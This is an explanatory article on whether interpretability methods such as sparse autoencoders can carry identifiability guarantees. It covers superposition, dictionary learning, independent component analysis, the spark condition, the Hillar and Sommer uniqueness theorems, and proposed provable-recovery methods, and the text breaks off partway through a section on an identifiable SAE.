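# Should interpretability methods carry identifiability guarantees?

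## Why many dictionaries can fit the same activations

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computation inside it. Researchers often begin by recording the network's internal activity and breaking it into parts called features, hoping that each corresponds to something a person could name. The standard tools for this come from dictionary learning, a branch of signal processing, and share its old problem that many different sets of features can account for the same activity equally well.

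Some researchers want decomposition methods that carry an identifiability guarantee, roughly a theorem that only one answer fits if stated assumptions hold. Others ask whether people can understand the features and whether the features help with real tasks, and do not much mind if another set would have worked as well. The choice matters most when someone wants to rely on a particular feature. If an auditor reports that a model has a feature for deception, but an equally good decomposition of the same model has none, it is not clear what the auditor has found.

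### Activations, features and superposition

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token. This list, treated as a vector, is the activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, it has 2,304 numbers. Many vision models do much the same for each patch of an image.

The individual numbers in a network's activations, or neurons, sometimes have a clear meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to neurons in an image classifier that clearly detect curves. But in large language models such neurons seem to be rare, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In some parts of a network, there is no reason to expect individual numbers to be meaningful. One example is word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a network's input. If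 we apply an invertible linear transformation M to all the embeddings and M⁻¹ to the weights that come next, every number in the embeddings changes but the model behaves identically. The model's behaviour therefore gives us no reason to prefer the old coordinates over the new ones.

So researchers look at directions instead. A feature here is a direction in activation space that someone proposes as a unit of what the network represents. Whether such units are real or only convenient is part of the dispute. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if there were a direction for gender. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) fed a vision network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both. The sum of the first two activations was close to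 the third, though adding the raw pixels of two pictures gives no such match.

If this holds generally, an activation x is a weighted sum of feature directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The directions d₁ to dₘ make up the dictionary, and each direction is an atom. The coefficients z₁ to zₘ are the code for a given input, and the code is sparse if most of them are zero. This linear picture probably does not hold in every case. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists several representations that do not fit it and treats it as a useful approximation in some settings.

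The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features than their activations have dimensions, so a network with 2,304 numbers per activation could represent many more than 2,304 features. A space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active often, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, because an active feature looks a little like its neighbours being active too, but the interference is small if features seldom occur together. For large language models superposition is still a hypothesis, as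 Barez and colleagues stress, and neurons can respond to unrelated things for other reasons. But it is the main motivation for the method that most of this debate is about.

### The sparse autoencoder

Suppose that each activation is a sum of a few features out of a very large stock, and that nobody knows the stock. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find it. Its encoder turns an activation x into a code z: it multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and replaces every negative number with zero. Its decoder multiplies the code by the dictionary, usually adds a constant vector, and so produces a rebuilt activation x̂. Training adjusts both halves to make this quantity, the loss, small on average over a large collection of activations:

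‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Researchers would prefer to penalise the number of non-zero coefficients, but that number changes only in jumps, so it can't guide the gradual adjustments by which networks learn. They use the sum of absolute values as a substitute. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients for each input.

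These dictionaries are big. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 32 atoms per activation dimension, or 73,728 for Gemma-2-2B. Training uses no labels. Afterwards, a person or another language model looks at the inputs on which an atom is most active and writes down what they seem to have in common.

### What reconstruction error leaves open

Now take away the sparsity penalty, the constants and the step that sets negative numbers to zero. What remains is a plain linear autoencoder, with an encoder matrix W and a decoder matrix D, which rebuilds x as DWx. Choose any invertible matrix G. Let the encoder remix its code with G, and let the decoder undo the remixing with G⁻¹:

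(DG⁻¹)(GW)x = DWx

The output is the same for every x, so the error is too, and collecting more data cannot help. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) explain in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* that the autoencoder learns which subspace the data mostly occupy, but that no set of axes within that subspace is better than another. They also found that penalizing the squared size of the weights, which is routine in machine learning, narrows the freedom from all invertible matrices to rotations and reflections, of which there are still infinitely many.

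A small example shows why this is a problem for anyone who wants to interpret the atoms. Suppose d₁ is a direction for "cat", d₂ is a direction for "car", and a picture has the code (3, 1). We can replace the two coefficients with their sum and difference, (4, 2), and the atoms with (d₁ + d₂)/2 and (d₁ − d₂)/2. The rebuilt activation is still 3d₁ + d₂, but the new dictionary has one atom for cat-plus-car and another for cat-minus-car. Elhage and colleagues use this pair as an example of things that seem to be mixtures of features rather than features in their own right. Most people would agree, but the reconstruction error is the same for both dictionaries, so any reason to prefer the first has to come from somewhere else.

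### How sparsity helps

The shape of the data can help single out one dictionary, but it gives no help when the sources are independent and Gaussian. Suppose two independent sources each produce a number for every input, and both numbers follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance one. Plotted as pairs, they form a round cloud, because the density at a point is proportional to exp(−½(x₁² + x₂²)) and so depends only on the distance from the centre. The cloud therefore looks the same however the axes are rotated, which statisticians have known for decades as the problem of factor rotation. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a counting argument for n sources. A Gaussian distribution is fully described by its means and covariances, and the roughly n²/2 distinct covariances are too few to determine the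 n² entries of the unknown mixing matrix. A sparsity penalty doesn't help in the two-source example, because a point's absolute coefficients sum to about 1.60 on average whichever way the axes point.

Now suppose the two sources are rarely active together. Most inputs activate only one source or neither, so the data lie along two axes that are easy to see. The penalty is also lower in these axes. For example, the absolute coefficients of the point (1, 0) sum to 1 in the true axes. In axes turned by 45 degrees, its coordinates are about 0.71 and −0.71, and their absolute values sum to about 1.41. Both sets of axes reconstruct the point perfectly, but the penalty is 41 percent higher in the turned axes.

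No other pair of atoms of length one can match the true axes on such data. When vectors add up to a point at distance 1 from the centre, their lengths must sum to at least 1, and the sum is exactly 1 only if all the vectors point straight at it. So each axis needs its own atom. If atoms could have any length, an SAE could halve every coefficient and double the length of every atom, which would halve the penalty without making anything sparser. Barez and colleagues say this is why researchers usually fix the length of the atoms.

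The assumption that sources are rarely active together also matters. At the point (1, 1), where both sources are on, the absolute coefficients sum to 2 in the true axes but only 1.41 in the turned ones, because the point lies along one of the turned axes. If both sources are on in a fraction p of the active points and only one is on in the rest, the average sum is 1 + p in the true axes and 1.41 in the turned ones. The true axes therefore give the lower average only while p is below about 0.41. Features that really are sparse can fall well below that limit. For example, two independent sources that are each active on 5 percent of inputs coincide on fewer than 3 percent of the inputs where either is active. But features that often occur together could break the assumption. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, draws the same contrast for larger dictionaries.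 The error that principal component analysis (the usual method for finding the directions in which data vary most) minimises does not change when the dictionary rotates, whereas rotating a sparse dictionary and its codes will generally destroy the sparsity.

The theory of independent component analysis (ICA), a method for separating mixed signals, gives precise conditions under which this rotation ambiguity disappears. Comon (1994), in *Independent component analysis, a new concept?*, presented ICA as an extension of principal component analysis, which can impose independence only up to the second order (variances and correlations). The theorem assumes as many measurements as sources, an invertible mixing matrix, and independent sources of which at most one is Gaussian. Any linear transformation that makes the outputs independent again then recovers the original sources, apart from their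 order, sign and scale. These remain undetermined because one can list the sources in a different order, or multiply a source by −2 and divide its column of the mixing matrix by −2, without changing the data. Intuitively, a sum of independent quantities tends to look more Gaussian than the quantities themselves, so the least Gaussian directions are the unmixed ones. Sparse sources, which are zero most of the time and occasionally large, are strongly non-Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics to work by Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s, and Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, notes that the exception for Gaussian sources is not an artefact of the proofs.

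### More atoms than dimensions

Comon's theorem does not cover superposition. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that dictionary learning is closely related to ICA but allows for noise and has more components than measurements. In the earlier example, cat is at (1, 0) and car is at (0, 1). If we add a third atom of length one halfway between them, a picture with both a cat and a car needs one active coefficient instead of two. The sparsity penalty falls from 2 to 1.41, and the reconstruction is still perfect. An SAE with spare atoms can therefore lower its loss by devoting one to cats with cars, so sparsity can favor a three-atom dictionary even though the data came from two sources.

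Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs that reconstruct activations well also find the true features. They built 100-dimensional artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. Then they trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and sparsity. In the more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four explained about 71 percent of the variance in the data. Three of them found only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all of them the most common ones, and the TopK SAE found 43 percent. When every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE found 99.9 percent, while the other three found almost none and still explained about two thirds of the variance.

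The TopK result in the even-handed version of that last comparison means that the right answer could be found from the data, so the other three failed because of their methods. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that a hard limit on the number of active coefficients leaves less room for alternative representations. Klindt and colleagues blame the encoder. In theory, sparse codes can be recovered up to order and scale under suitable conditions, but an SAE's encoder, a single matrix followed by a cut-off at zero, is too simple to achieve the best possible recovery. Someone who saw only the reconstruction scores would not have known that the three methods had failed.

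Researchers can respond to this ambiguity in two broad ways. The first is to constrain the method, or even the network it studies, until they can prove that only one dictionary fits, apart from harmless differences such as order and scale. The survey by Barez and colleagues describes a project of this kind, which fine-tunes a language model together with its SAE and keeps the atoms at right angles to one another. The second is to accept the ambiguity and judge dictionaries by whether people can read them and what they are useful for. The same survey's practical advice leans this way, recommending that SAE features be presented as "one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features". On this view, an atom for cats with cars is not a mistake as long as it helps someone predict what the model will do.

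## What an identifiability guarantee says and what it leaves open

An identifiability guarantee has four parts: the quantity sought, the evidence, the assumptions, and the equivalence class, which is the set of answers that fit the evidence equally well. In Comon's theorem on independent component analysis, the quantity sought is the mixing matrix, and the evidence is the full distribution of the measurements, which would take unlimited data to know. The assumptions concern the sources and the matrix. The equivalence class contains every matrix that differs from the true one only in the order, sign and scale of its columns.

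Interpretability claims are often vague about which quantity is being sought. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of asking whether something is "the honesty feature". The question may be whether a direction in the activations predicts honest answers, or whether pushing the activation along that direction would make the answers more honest. These are different quantities, and a guarantee about one does not cover the other.

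The equivalence class matters just as much. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, restate a 2021 theorem by Roeder, Metz and Kingma that covers language models. If two models of the same design both reach the lowest possible loss on unlimited data, then under mild conditions their representations just before the output are the same up to an invertible linear transformation. This still allows the transformation that turned "cat" and "car" into their sum and difference. Naming individual features requires a much smaller equivalence class, usually one that allows differences only in the features' order, scale and sign. Those differences are harmless because only convention could settle them. For example, a feature for horizontal position could count from left to right or from right to left.

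### The same answer or the right answer

People use "identifiable" for two properties that can come apart. Suppose that two training runs both reach the lowest possible loss, and call the representations they produce f and f′. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues call a method statistically identifiable if, for any two such runs,

‖f − h(f′)‖ ≤ ε

for some harmless transformation h, such as a reordering. The tolerance ε is zero if the agreement is exact. They call a method structurally identifiable if every such run satisfies

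‖h(f) − u‖ ≤ ε

where u stands for the hidden variables that generated the data. Put simply, statistical identifiability means that ideal trainings agree with each other, and structural identifiability means that they agree with the truth.

Their example of the difference is a straight line fitted to a curve. Suppose that y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. With unlimited data, everyone who fits a line by least squares will get y = x − 1/6. The line is therefore statistically identifiable, even though the true relationship is a curve.

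Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, since runs that are all close to the truth must be close to each other. But structural identifiability needs a stronger premise, that the data came from a process of the assumed form. For dictionaries, this means assuming that the network has a definite set of features to recover, which is part of what the two sides dispute. In Comon's setting the distinction hardly matters, because if the data are not a linear mixture of independent sources, there may be no independent decomposition, and then the uniqueness theorem does not apply.

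Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask only for the statistical version. Since nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against, they compare SAEs from two training runs instead. They ask that the two dictionaries and the two sets of codes nearly match after reordering and changes of sign, which they call a "bare minimum" because two runs that uncover different mechanisms cannot both be right.

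That argument works if each run is supposed to return the complete list. Two incomplete lists can differ without either being wrong, just as two birdwatchers can see different birds in the same wood. Agreement alone is also easy to achieve. A method that ignored the activations and always returned the same 4,096 arbitrary directions would produce perfect agreement between runs.

### A known dictionary may not fix the code

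Suppose we know the correct dictionary, and its atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, the earlier atoms for cat, car and cat-with-car. The codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, √2) both rebuild the point (1, 1) exactly, and neither has more than two active atoms. If the only rule is that at most two atoms may be active, we still can't tell whether the network represented cat and car as two separate concepts or cat-with-car as one.

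The second code is sparser, but sparsity cannot settle every case. The point (3, 1) is three times the first atom plus the second, and also twice the first atom plus √2 times the third, so two atoms are active either way. Preferring the smaller sum of absolute coefficients would break the tie in favor of the code with the third atom, at 3.41 against 4. Any other fixed rule would also break the tie. We would then make the same choice every time, but the choice would come from the rule and might not match what the network represents.

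*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* also shows that, for SAEs in general, exact reconstruction with the correct dictionary does not guarantee the correct codes. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello prove this with a construction much like the one above. Their dictionary contains two different pairs of atoms that span the same plane. For any encoder that uses this plane, there is another that reconstructs equally well but sometimes activates different atoms.

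A requirement known as the spark condition rules this out. Write D for the dictionary, with the atoms as its columns, and call a code k-sparse if at most k of its entries are non-zero. As Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, state it, the condition is that for any two k-sparse codes z and z′,

if Dz = Dz′, then z = z′.

The condition means that different k-sparse codes always produce different activations. The difference between two k-sparse codes has at most 2k non-zero entries, so the condition is equivalent to requiring that, in any group of up to 2k atoms, none is a weighted sum of the others. The three-atom dictionary satisfies it for k = 1, because no two of its atoms are parallel, but not for k = 2, because the third atom is a weighted sum of the first two.

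*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that almost every dictionary passes this test if the activations have at least 2k dimensions. With 40 active atoms that means 80 dimensions, and even small language models have several hundred. But training does not pick dictionaries at random, so a trained dictionary could be an exception. Checking a particular dictionary is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. Going through every group of 80 atoms in a dictionary of 4,096 would mean checking about 10¹⁷⁰ groups.

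A dictionary can also meet the condition by a margin too small to be useful. Suppose we tilt the third atom out of the plane to point along (1, 1, 0.01). No activation now has two codes. But the two codes we started with, rescaled slightly, produce activations only 0.01 apart, so anyone whose reconstruction error is larger than that still can't tell which code is right. Later work therefore often relies on stronger conditions, such as restricted isometry, that require a margin.

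### The Hillar and Sommer theorem

So far we have assumed that we know the dictionary. Hillar and Sommer ask when someone who has only the activations can recover both the dictionary and the codes. Write "m choose k" for the number of ways to pick k atoms out of m. Their main theorem is that one can write down a list of

k × (m choose k)²

k-sparse codes with the following property. Take any dictionary of m atoms that satisfies the spark condition, and use it to turn the listed codes into activations. Then any dictionary of m atoms that rebuilds those activations exactly from k-sparse codes is the original one, up to order and scale, and its codes match too. The rival dictionary does not have to satisfy the spark condition itself. An earlier theorem had assumed that it did.

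The proof is easiest to see with k = 1. Each activation then lies along a single atom, so m activations, one per atom, lie on m different lines. Another dictionary of m atoms that also uses one atom per activation must have exactly one atom on each line. Its atoms can therefore differ from the originals only in length and sign.

For larger k, each group of k atoms spans a flat, k-dimensional slice of activation space. The list contains k × (m choose k) codes for each group. The rival dictionary has only (m choose k) groups, so at least k of those activations must use the same rival group. The codes are chosen so that any k activations from one slice determine it, so the original group and the rival group span the same slice. Intersecting the matching slices gives smaller slices that also match, and eventually single lines, as in the case of k = 1. With four atoms and k = 2, for instance,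 there are six pairs, and each needs 12 codes, for a total of 72.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms and k = 40 on activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. There are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 atoms out of 4,096, so the theorem requires about 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ specially chosen codes. The training data contained only 512 million tokens, or about 5 × 10⁸.

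The theorem gives a number of codes that is enough for any dictionary, but it does not show that fewer would fail, so it does not rule out identifying a dictionary of this size with less data. Hillar and Sommer also show that if the dictionary is fixed first and the coefficients are drawn at random, k + 1 codes for each group suffice with probability one. In this case that comes to about 10⁹⁸ codes, which is far fewer but still too many to collect. However, they also mention computer experiments in which dictionary learning succeeded with less data than their theorems require. The TopK SAE that found nearly all of Korznikov and colleagues' equally common features is another example, since its training set must have been far smaller than these counts.

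Garfinkle and Hillar show that some of the excess comes from requiring the data to contain every group of k atoms. It is enough that each atom belongs to the same number of groups and that the groups containing a given atom have no other atom in common. If "cat" only ever appeared together with "car", for example, nothing in the data could separate them. Suppose nine atoms are arranged in a three-by-three grid, and the groups are its rows and columns. Each atom is the only one shared by its row and its column, so these six groups are enough, instead of all 84 possible groups of three.

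Each of those groups still needs a very large number of codes, because the rival dictionary may use any combination of its own atoms. The total becomes practical if k stays fixed as the dictionary grows, or if we assume that the rival also uses relatively few combinations. The second assumption may well be reasonable for language, where most sets of 40 features probably never occur together, but it is an extra assumption about the solutions training finds and would need to be justified.

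### What does not follow from uniqueness

Even if all its assumptions hold, a uniqueness theorem does not provide a method for finding the unique answer. Hillar and Sommer do not establish when training converges to a solution their theorem covers. They point out that dictionary-learning problems are typically non-convex, so a training run can settle on a solution that is not the best one. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello suspect that optimisation is the main reason their own SAEs still differ from run to run on real activations.

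Finite data are a separate problem. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues define identifiability "in the limit" and say they do not treat finite samples or imperfect optimisation. A stronger result, usually called provable recovery, has to deal with both. It shows that a particular algorithm comes close to the true dictionary given a stated amount of data. Identifiability alone does not imply this.

Uniqueness also doesn't show that the network uses a feature. An SAE is trained only on the activations at one layer. Suppose one direction there encodes sentence length, but every later layer multiplies it by zero. A perfect method would include that direction in its dictionary, but removing it from the activations would not change the model's output. Joshi and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which activations at some layer accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request. This might be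 because the activations influence the refusal, or because an earlier layer influences both. To tell these apart, researchers have to change the activations and check whether refusal changes. Even then, Joshi and colleagues would conclude only that the change affects refusal under the conditions tested, not that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism.

A correctly recovered feature may also look meaningless, so judging a dictionary by its appearance can lead someone to reject a correct one. Hillar and Sommer discuss an experiment on small patches of natural photographs. Sparse coding of such patches normally produces atoms that look like short edges at various angles. If a random matrix first compresses the patches to half their size, the learned atoms look like noise. But the codes are the same as before, up to order and scale, and comparing them with the original patches recovers the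 edges.

The unique answer can also be a mixture of things that people would rather keep apart. Joshi and colleagues give the example of the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of texts that differ in some of their concepts. It provably recovers whatever varies between the texts, but if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, it will not recover them separately. Conversely, features that people find easy to interpret need not be unique.

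Lastly, a unique dictionary may still be incomplete. Hillar and Sommer's theorem takes the number of atoms as given, but nobody knows the right number for a language model. Garfinkle and Hillar work out what is still guaranteed if the learned dictionary is too large. If each true atom belongs to r groups in the data, the guarantee covers r − 1 fewer true atoms for each spare atom in the dictionary. Suppose that 4,096 true atoms are arranged in a circle and the groups are all the runs of 40 neighbours, so that r = 40. If the learned dictionary has 100 spare atoms, or 2.4 percent too many, the guarantee covers only 196 of the true atoms, though the dictionary may also contain the rest.

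If the dictionary is too small, some features must be missing or merged, and these are unlikely to be a random selection. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs with 80 atoms on artificial data with 800 true features, divided into ten clusters of unequal frequency. The number of atoms per cluster grew roughly as the cluster's frequency to the power 1.4. The most common cluster was ten times as common as the rarest, so it received about 25 times as many atoms.

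### When the assumptions hold only roughly

The theorems above that guarantee exact recovery also assume exact reconstruction, which real SAEs do not come close to achieving. On Pythia-160M, the TopK SAE that Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello trained had a mean squared error of 0.166 on activations scaled to length one, about a sixth of the squared length. If the 40 active atoms were at right angles and shared the other five sixths equally, each would account for about 2 percent, and the unreconstructed part would be as large as eight active atoms combined.

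Song and colleagues rely on strong assumptions to get an exact result when they apply Hillar and Sommer's theorem to TopK SAEs. To prove that a trained SAE satisfies the spark condition, they assume zero reconstruction error and that every possible k-sparse code appears in the training data. There are infinitely many such codes, so no finite data set can meet the second assumption exactly. Song and colleagues treat it as an ideal that diverse training data can approximate. That seems sensible as practical advice, but their proof does not establish how good the approximation has to be.

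Garfinkle and Hillar prove a guarantee for imperfect reconstruction. Suppose a rival dictionary has the right number of atoms and reconstructs every activation to within a distance ε. If ε is below a certain threshold, then every true atom lies within Cε of some atom in the rival dictionary, after reordering and rescaling, where C is a constant that depends on the true dictionary and codes. This is useful because it means a slightly inaccurate model of the data will have slightly inaccurate atoms rather than completely different ones.

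Above the threshold, the guarantee can fail altogether. Suppose every activation is either exactly "cat" or exactly "car", and these are vectors of length one at right angles. A single atom halfway between them rebuilds both with an error of about 0.71. If we accept errors of that size, this atom is as acceptable as the two true ones, and more data of the same kind will not help. Garfinkle and Hillar give formulas for the threshold and for C, but nobody knows how to compute them efficiently in general. The formulas also assume the worst possible pattern of errors. Garfinkle and Hillar suggest that random noise might do much less damage, but an SAE's errors may not be random, since they could include whole features that it missed.

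Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello prove a similar result for pairs of SAEs. Under conditions that include a form of restricted isometry, the differences between the two dictionaries and between their codes shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. After a conference had accepted the paper, they translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and found that one assumption, about how varied the codes for each group of atoms have to be, was too weak. They strengthened it and repaired the proof.

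The repaired theorem applies only if the reconstruction error is below a limit that shrinks as (m choose k) grows. With 4,096 atoms and k = 40, the limit is smaller than 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰, whereas the errors of the trained SAEs had a typical length of about 0.4. The limit comes from a worst-case argument, so the true tolerance could be far larger, but the proof does not establish how large. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello do not claim that their SAEs recover the true features, or that SAEs which agree on the training distribution would also agree outside it.

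## Methods designed to recover features provably

A uniqueness theorem does not necessarily provide a way to find the unique answer, and several research groups have recently proposed methods meant to find it. Some groups analyse or adjust the ordinary SAE. Others give it different data or change the network it is used to interpret.

### Recovery under extreme sparsity

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask when an ordinary SAE is enough to recover the true features. In their model, each true feature is zero with probability S, independently of the others, and an activation is the sum of the features that are present. The SAE has no bias terms or sparsity penalty, and its encoder uses the same directions as its decoder. It encodes an activation by measuring how far the activation extends along each direction and replacing negative results with zero.

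Even if the atoms are the true feature directions, the codes can be wrong. Suppose three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 on some input, and the second and third point in opposite directions. Those two mostly cancel, leaving 0.2 in the direction of the second, so the SAE returns (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second feature, which was the strongest, now looks weaker than the first, which was the weakest, and the third is missing.

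This loss has little to do with SAEs, because strengths of 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation as 1.0 and 0.8, and no method that uses only the activation could tell them apart. In another of Cui and colleagues' examples, more of the error comes from the encoder. Three features point 120 degrees apart in a plane, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0). The code (0.4, 0.2, 0) would rebuild the activation exactly, because equal amounts of the three features cancel out. It would still get the strengths wrong, but it would correctly show which two features are strongest.

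Both problems disappear as S approaches 1, because inputs then almost never contain more than one feature. If, in addition, no two feature directions form an acute angle, an active feature leaves every other atom at zero and the code is exactly right. But an n-dimensional space has room for at most 2n such directions, so the 3,200 features that Korznikov and colleagues packed into 100 dimensions could not meet the angle condition.

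Cui and colleagues also state that the correct solution is the only one in this limit if the SAE has exactly as many atoms as there are features. This cannot be true in general for a ReLU SAE, which only replaces negative activations with zero. Suppose the four true features point right, left, up and down, and only one is active at a time. Four atoms along the diagonals can rebuild (1, 0) perfectly by adding two neighboring diagonals, each scaled by 0.71, and the loss has no sparsity penalty to prevent this. A TopK SAE with k = 1 would rule out this solution because it would have to rebuild (1, 0) from a single diagonal and would get (0.5, 0.5). Sparse data therefore don't guarantee a unique solution unless something also limits the number of active atoms.

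Real features are probly not sparse enough for this theory anyway, so Cui and colleagues propose a remedy. An ordinary SAE minimises the error in the rebuilt activation, while the real aim is to minimise the error in the features. The gap between these errors comes from interference between feature directions. To narrow it, their reweighted SAE gives each number in the activation its own weight γ in the loss:

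γ₁²(x₁ − x̂₁)² + γ₂²(x₂ − x̂₂)² + …

Cui and colleagues give smaller weights to numbers that mix many features. Nobody knows which numbers do this in a real network, so they use variance as a stand-in for the amount of mixing. They reason that a number that reflects a single feature will usually be near zero and occasionally large.

On Pythia-160M, the small language model from the previous section, reweighting raised the automated interpretability score at all 12 layers, from an average of 76.1 percent to 79.8 percent. This score measures how well a written description of an atom predicts when the atom is active, so the increase is evidence that the atoms became easier to describe. It does not show that they are the true features. The theory does not show this either, because narrowing the gap between two errors does not amount to recovering a dictionary. Reweighting also assumes that some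 numbers in an activation mix fewer features than others, which there is no reason to expect in parts of a network with no preferred coordinates.

Another problem is that Cui and colleagues assume that features occur independently, but many concepts don't. For example, every cat is an animal. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies the properties an optimal dictionary must have, whatever process produced the data. One result is that, with the usual sparsity penalty, an optimal dictionary has no feature that is active only when another feature is.

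To see why, suppose a network represents a cat by adding a "cat" direction to an "animal" direction at right angles to it. With these two atoms, the absolute coefficients for a cat sum to 2. If we replace the "cat" atom with one halfway between the two directions, a cat needs only this new atom, with a coefficient of 1.41, and other animals still use the "animal" atom. The reconstruction is still perfect and the penalty is lower, but the "animal" atom no longer responds to cats. So an SAE can fail to recover a simple hierarchy even if its training goes perfectly. Dorrell warns that when a large SAE splits a feature for base64 text (a way of writing data as letters and digits) into separate features for its letters and digits, this is not evidence that the network lacks a general feature for base64.

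### Controlling how often each atom is active

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) go further and prove that a particular training algorithm finds the true features. In their model, each activation is a sum of at most s features with positive coefficients, where s is a small constant. Each feature must be reasonably strong when present, and different features must point in nearly perpendicular directions.

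Features must also rarely occur together, which is probably the hardest condition to meet. Among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any other given feature must be far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features. With 10,000 features, that means far below 1 percent. "Cat" and "animal" violate this condition because every input that contains a cat also contains an animal.

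Under these conditions, Chen and colleagues prove that the dictionary is approximately unique up to order, scale and splitting. Splitting means that a rival dictionary may replace one feature with several atoms, as long as some positive combination of them gives the original direction. The theorem can therefore cover rivals with more atoms than there are true features, which Hillar and Sommer's theorem does not. However, it only considers rivals that satisfy the same conditions as the true dictionary, a restriction Hillar and Sommer did not need.

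The training algorithm, group bias adaptation, controls how often each atom is active by adjusting its bias, the constant that the encoder adds for that atom. Lowering the bias makes the atom active on fewer inputs. In most SAEs, the biases are trained along with everything else, and how often an atom is active depends on the balance between the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. Chen and colleagues instead divide the atoms into groups and give each group a target frequency. They train the directions to reduce the reconstruction error and adjust the biases separately. After every 50 training steps, they check how often each atom has been active. If this is above the target, they lower the atom's bias by a small fraction of its strongest recent response. If the atom has hardly been active at all, they raise its bias. Every bias stays between −1 and 0.

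The method uses groups because some features are more common than others. According to the theory, an atom can recover a feature if the atom is active more often than the feature occurs, but less often than roughly the square root of that frequency. For a feature that occurs in one input out of 10,000, the range is 0.01 to 1 percent of inputs. A single target frequency would therefore miss either common features or rare ones.

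The recovery theorem covers a simpler algorithm with one group of atoms, fixed biases and a smoothed version of the cut-off at zero. This algorithm also scales the SAE's output down so far that the atoms don't affect each other's training. The theorem assumes that the true feature directions are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution and that no feature is much rarer than the others. If there are enough atoms, with high probability every true feature ends up with at least one atom pointing almost exactly along it. The number of training steps needed does not grow with the number of features.

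The proof relies on there being so many random atoms at the start that a few will, by chance, point slightly towards any given feature. Such an atom responds more strongly when the feature is present. Because its bias is low, the inputs that activate it contain the feature more often than inputs in general do, even if most of them lack it. Each training step moves the atom towards a weighted sum of these inputs. The feature's contributions to this sum all point the same way, while the inputs' other contents vary and tend to average out.

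This takes a lot of atoms. If each input contains s equally strong features, the theorem requires roughly

n × (1/p)ˢ

atoms, where p is the fraction of inputs on which an atom is active. In one set of simulations, there were 384 features and p was 1 percent. With three features per input, the formula gives about 384 million atoms, but Chen and colleagues' simulations used no more than about three atoms per feature. They explain the difference by the interaction between atoms, which the proof leaves out. Once an atom has captured a feature, that feature drops out of the reconstruction error and no longer attracts other atoms.

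The simulations support the condition on features occurring together. With 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery fell sharply as the rate of co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6 percent. The simulations also show that the groups help recover rare features. When half of the features were rarer than the rest, the single-group version missed many of the rarer ones once they were less than 0.3 times as common as the others. The grouped version still found a good share of them when they were less than a tenth as common.

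Chen and colleagues ran the full grouped algorithm, group bias adaptation, on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model from Alibaba, with about 66,000 atoms. It matched TopK SAEs in reconstruction error at the same sparsity and needed little tuning. They also trained each method three times and counted how many of the atoms that stood out most, the top 0.3 or 0.05 percent (about 200 or 33 atoms), had a close match in both of the other runs. Group bias adaptation was more consistent than TopK, but an ordinary SAE with a penalty on the absolute coefficients, which has no recovery theorem of this kind, was more consistent still in three of the four comparisons. The experiment neither confirms nor undermines the theorem, because the algorithm is not the one in the proof and nobody knows whether the model's features meet the conditions.

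### An SAE built to agree with itself

The identifiable SAE of Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello aims more modestly for two training runs to produce nearly the same dictionary and the same codes. They had proved that a fixed dictionary can leave the codes ambiguous, so they could not rely on the dictionary alone. They make three changes to a TopK SAE.

One method allows negative coefficients. An ordinary TopK SAE can add an atom but never subtract it, so its dictionary often contains both an atom and its near-opposite. This wastes atoms and conflicts with the standard theory, which assumes that no two atoms lie nearly along the same line. The signed version keeps the k coefficients largest in absolute value, a rule that Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2025.

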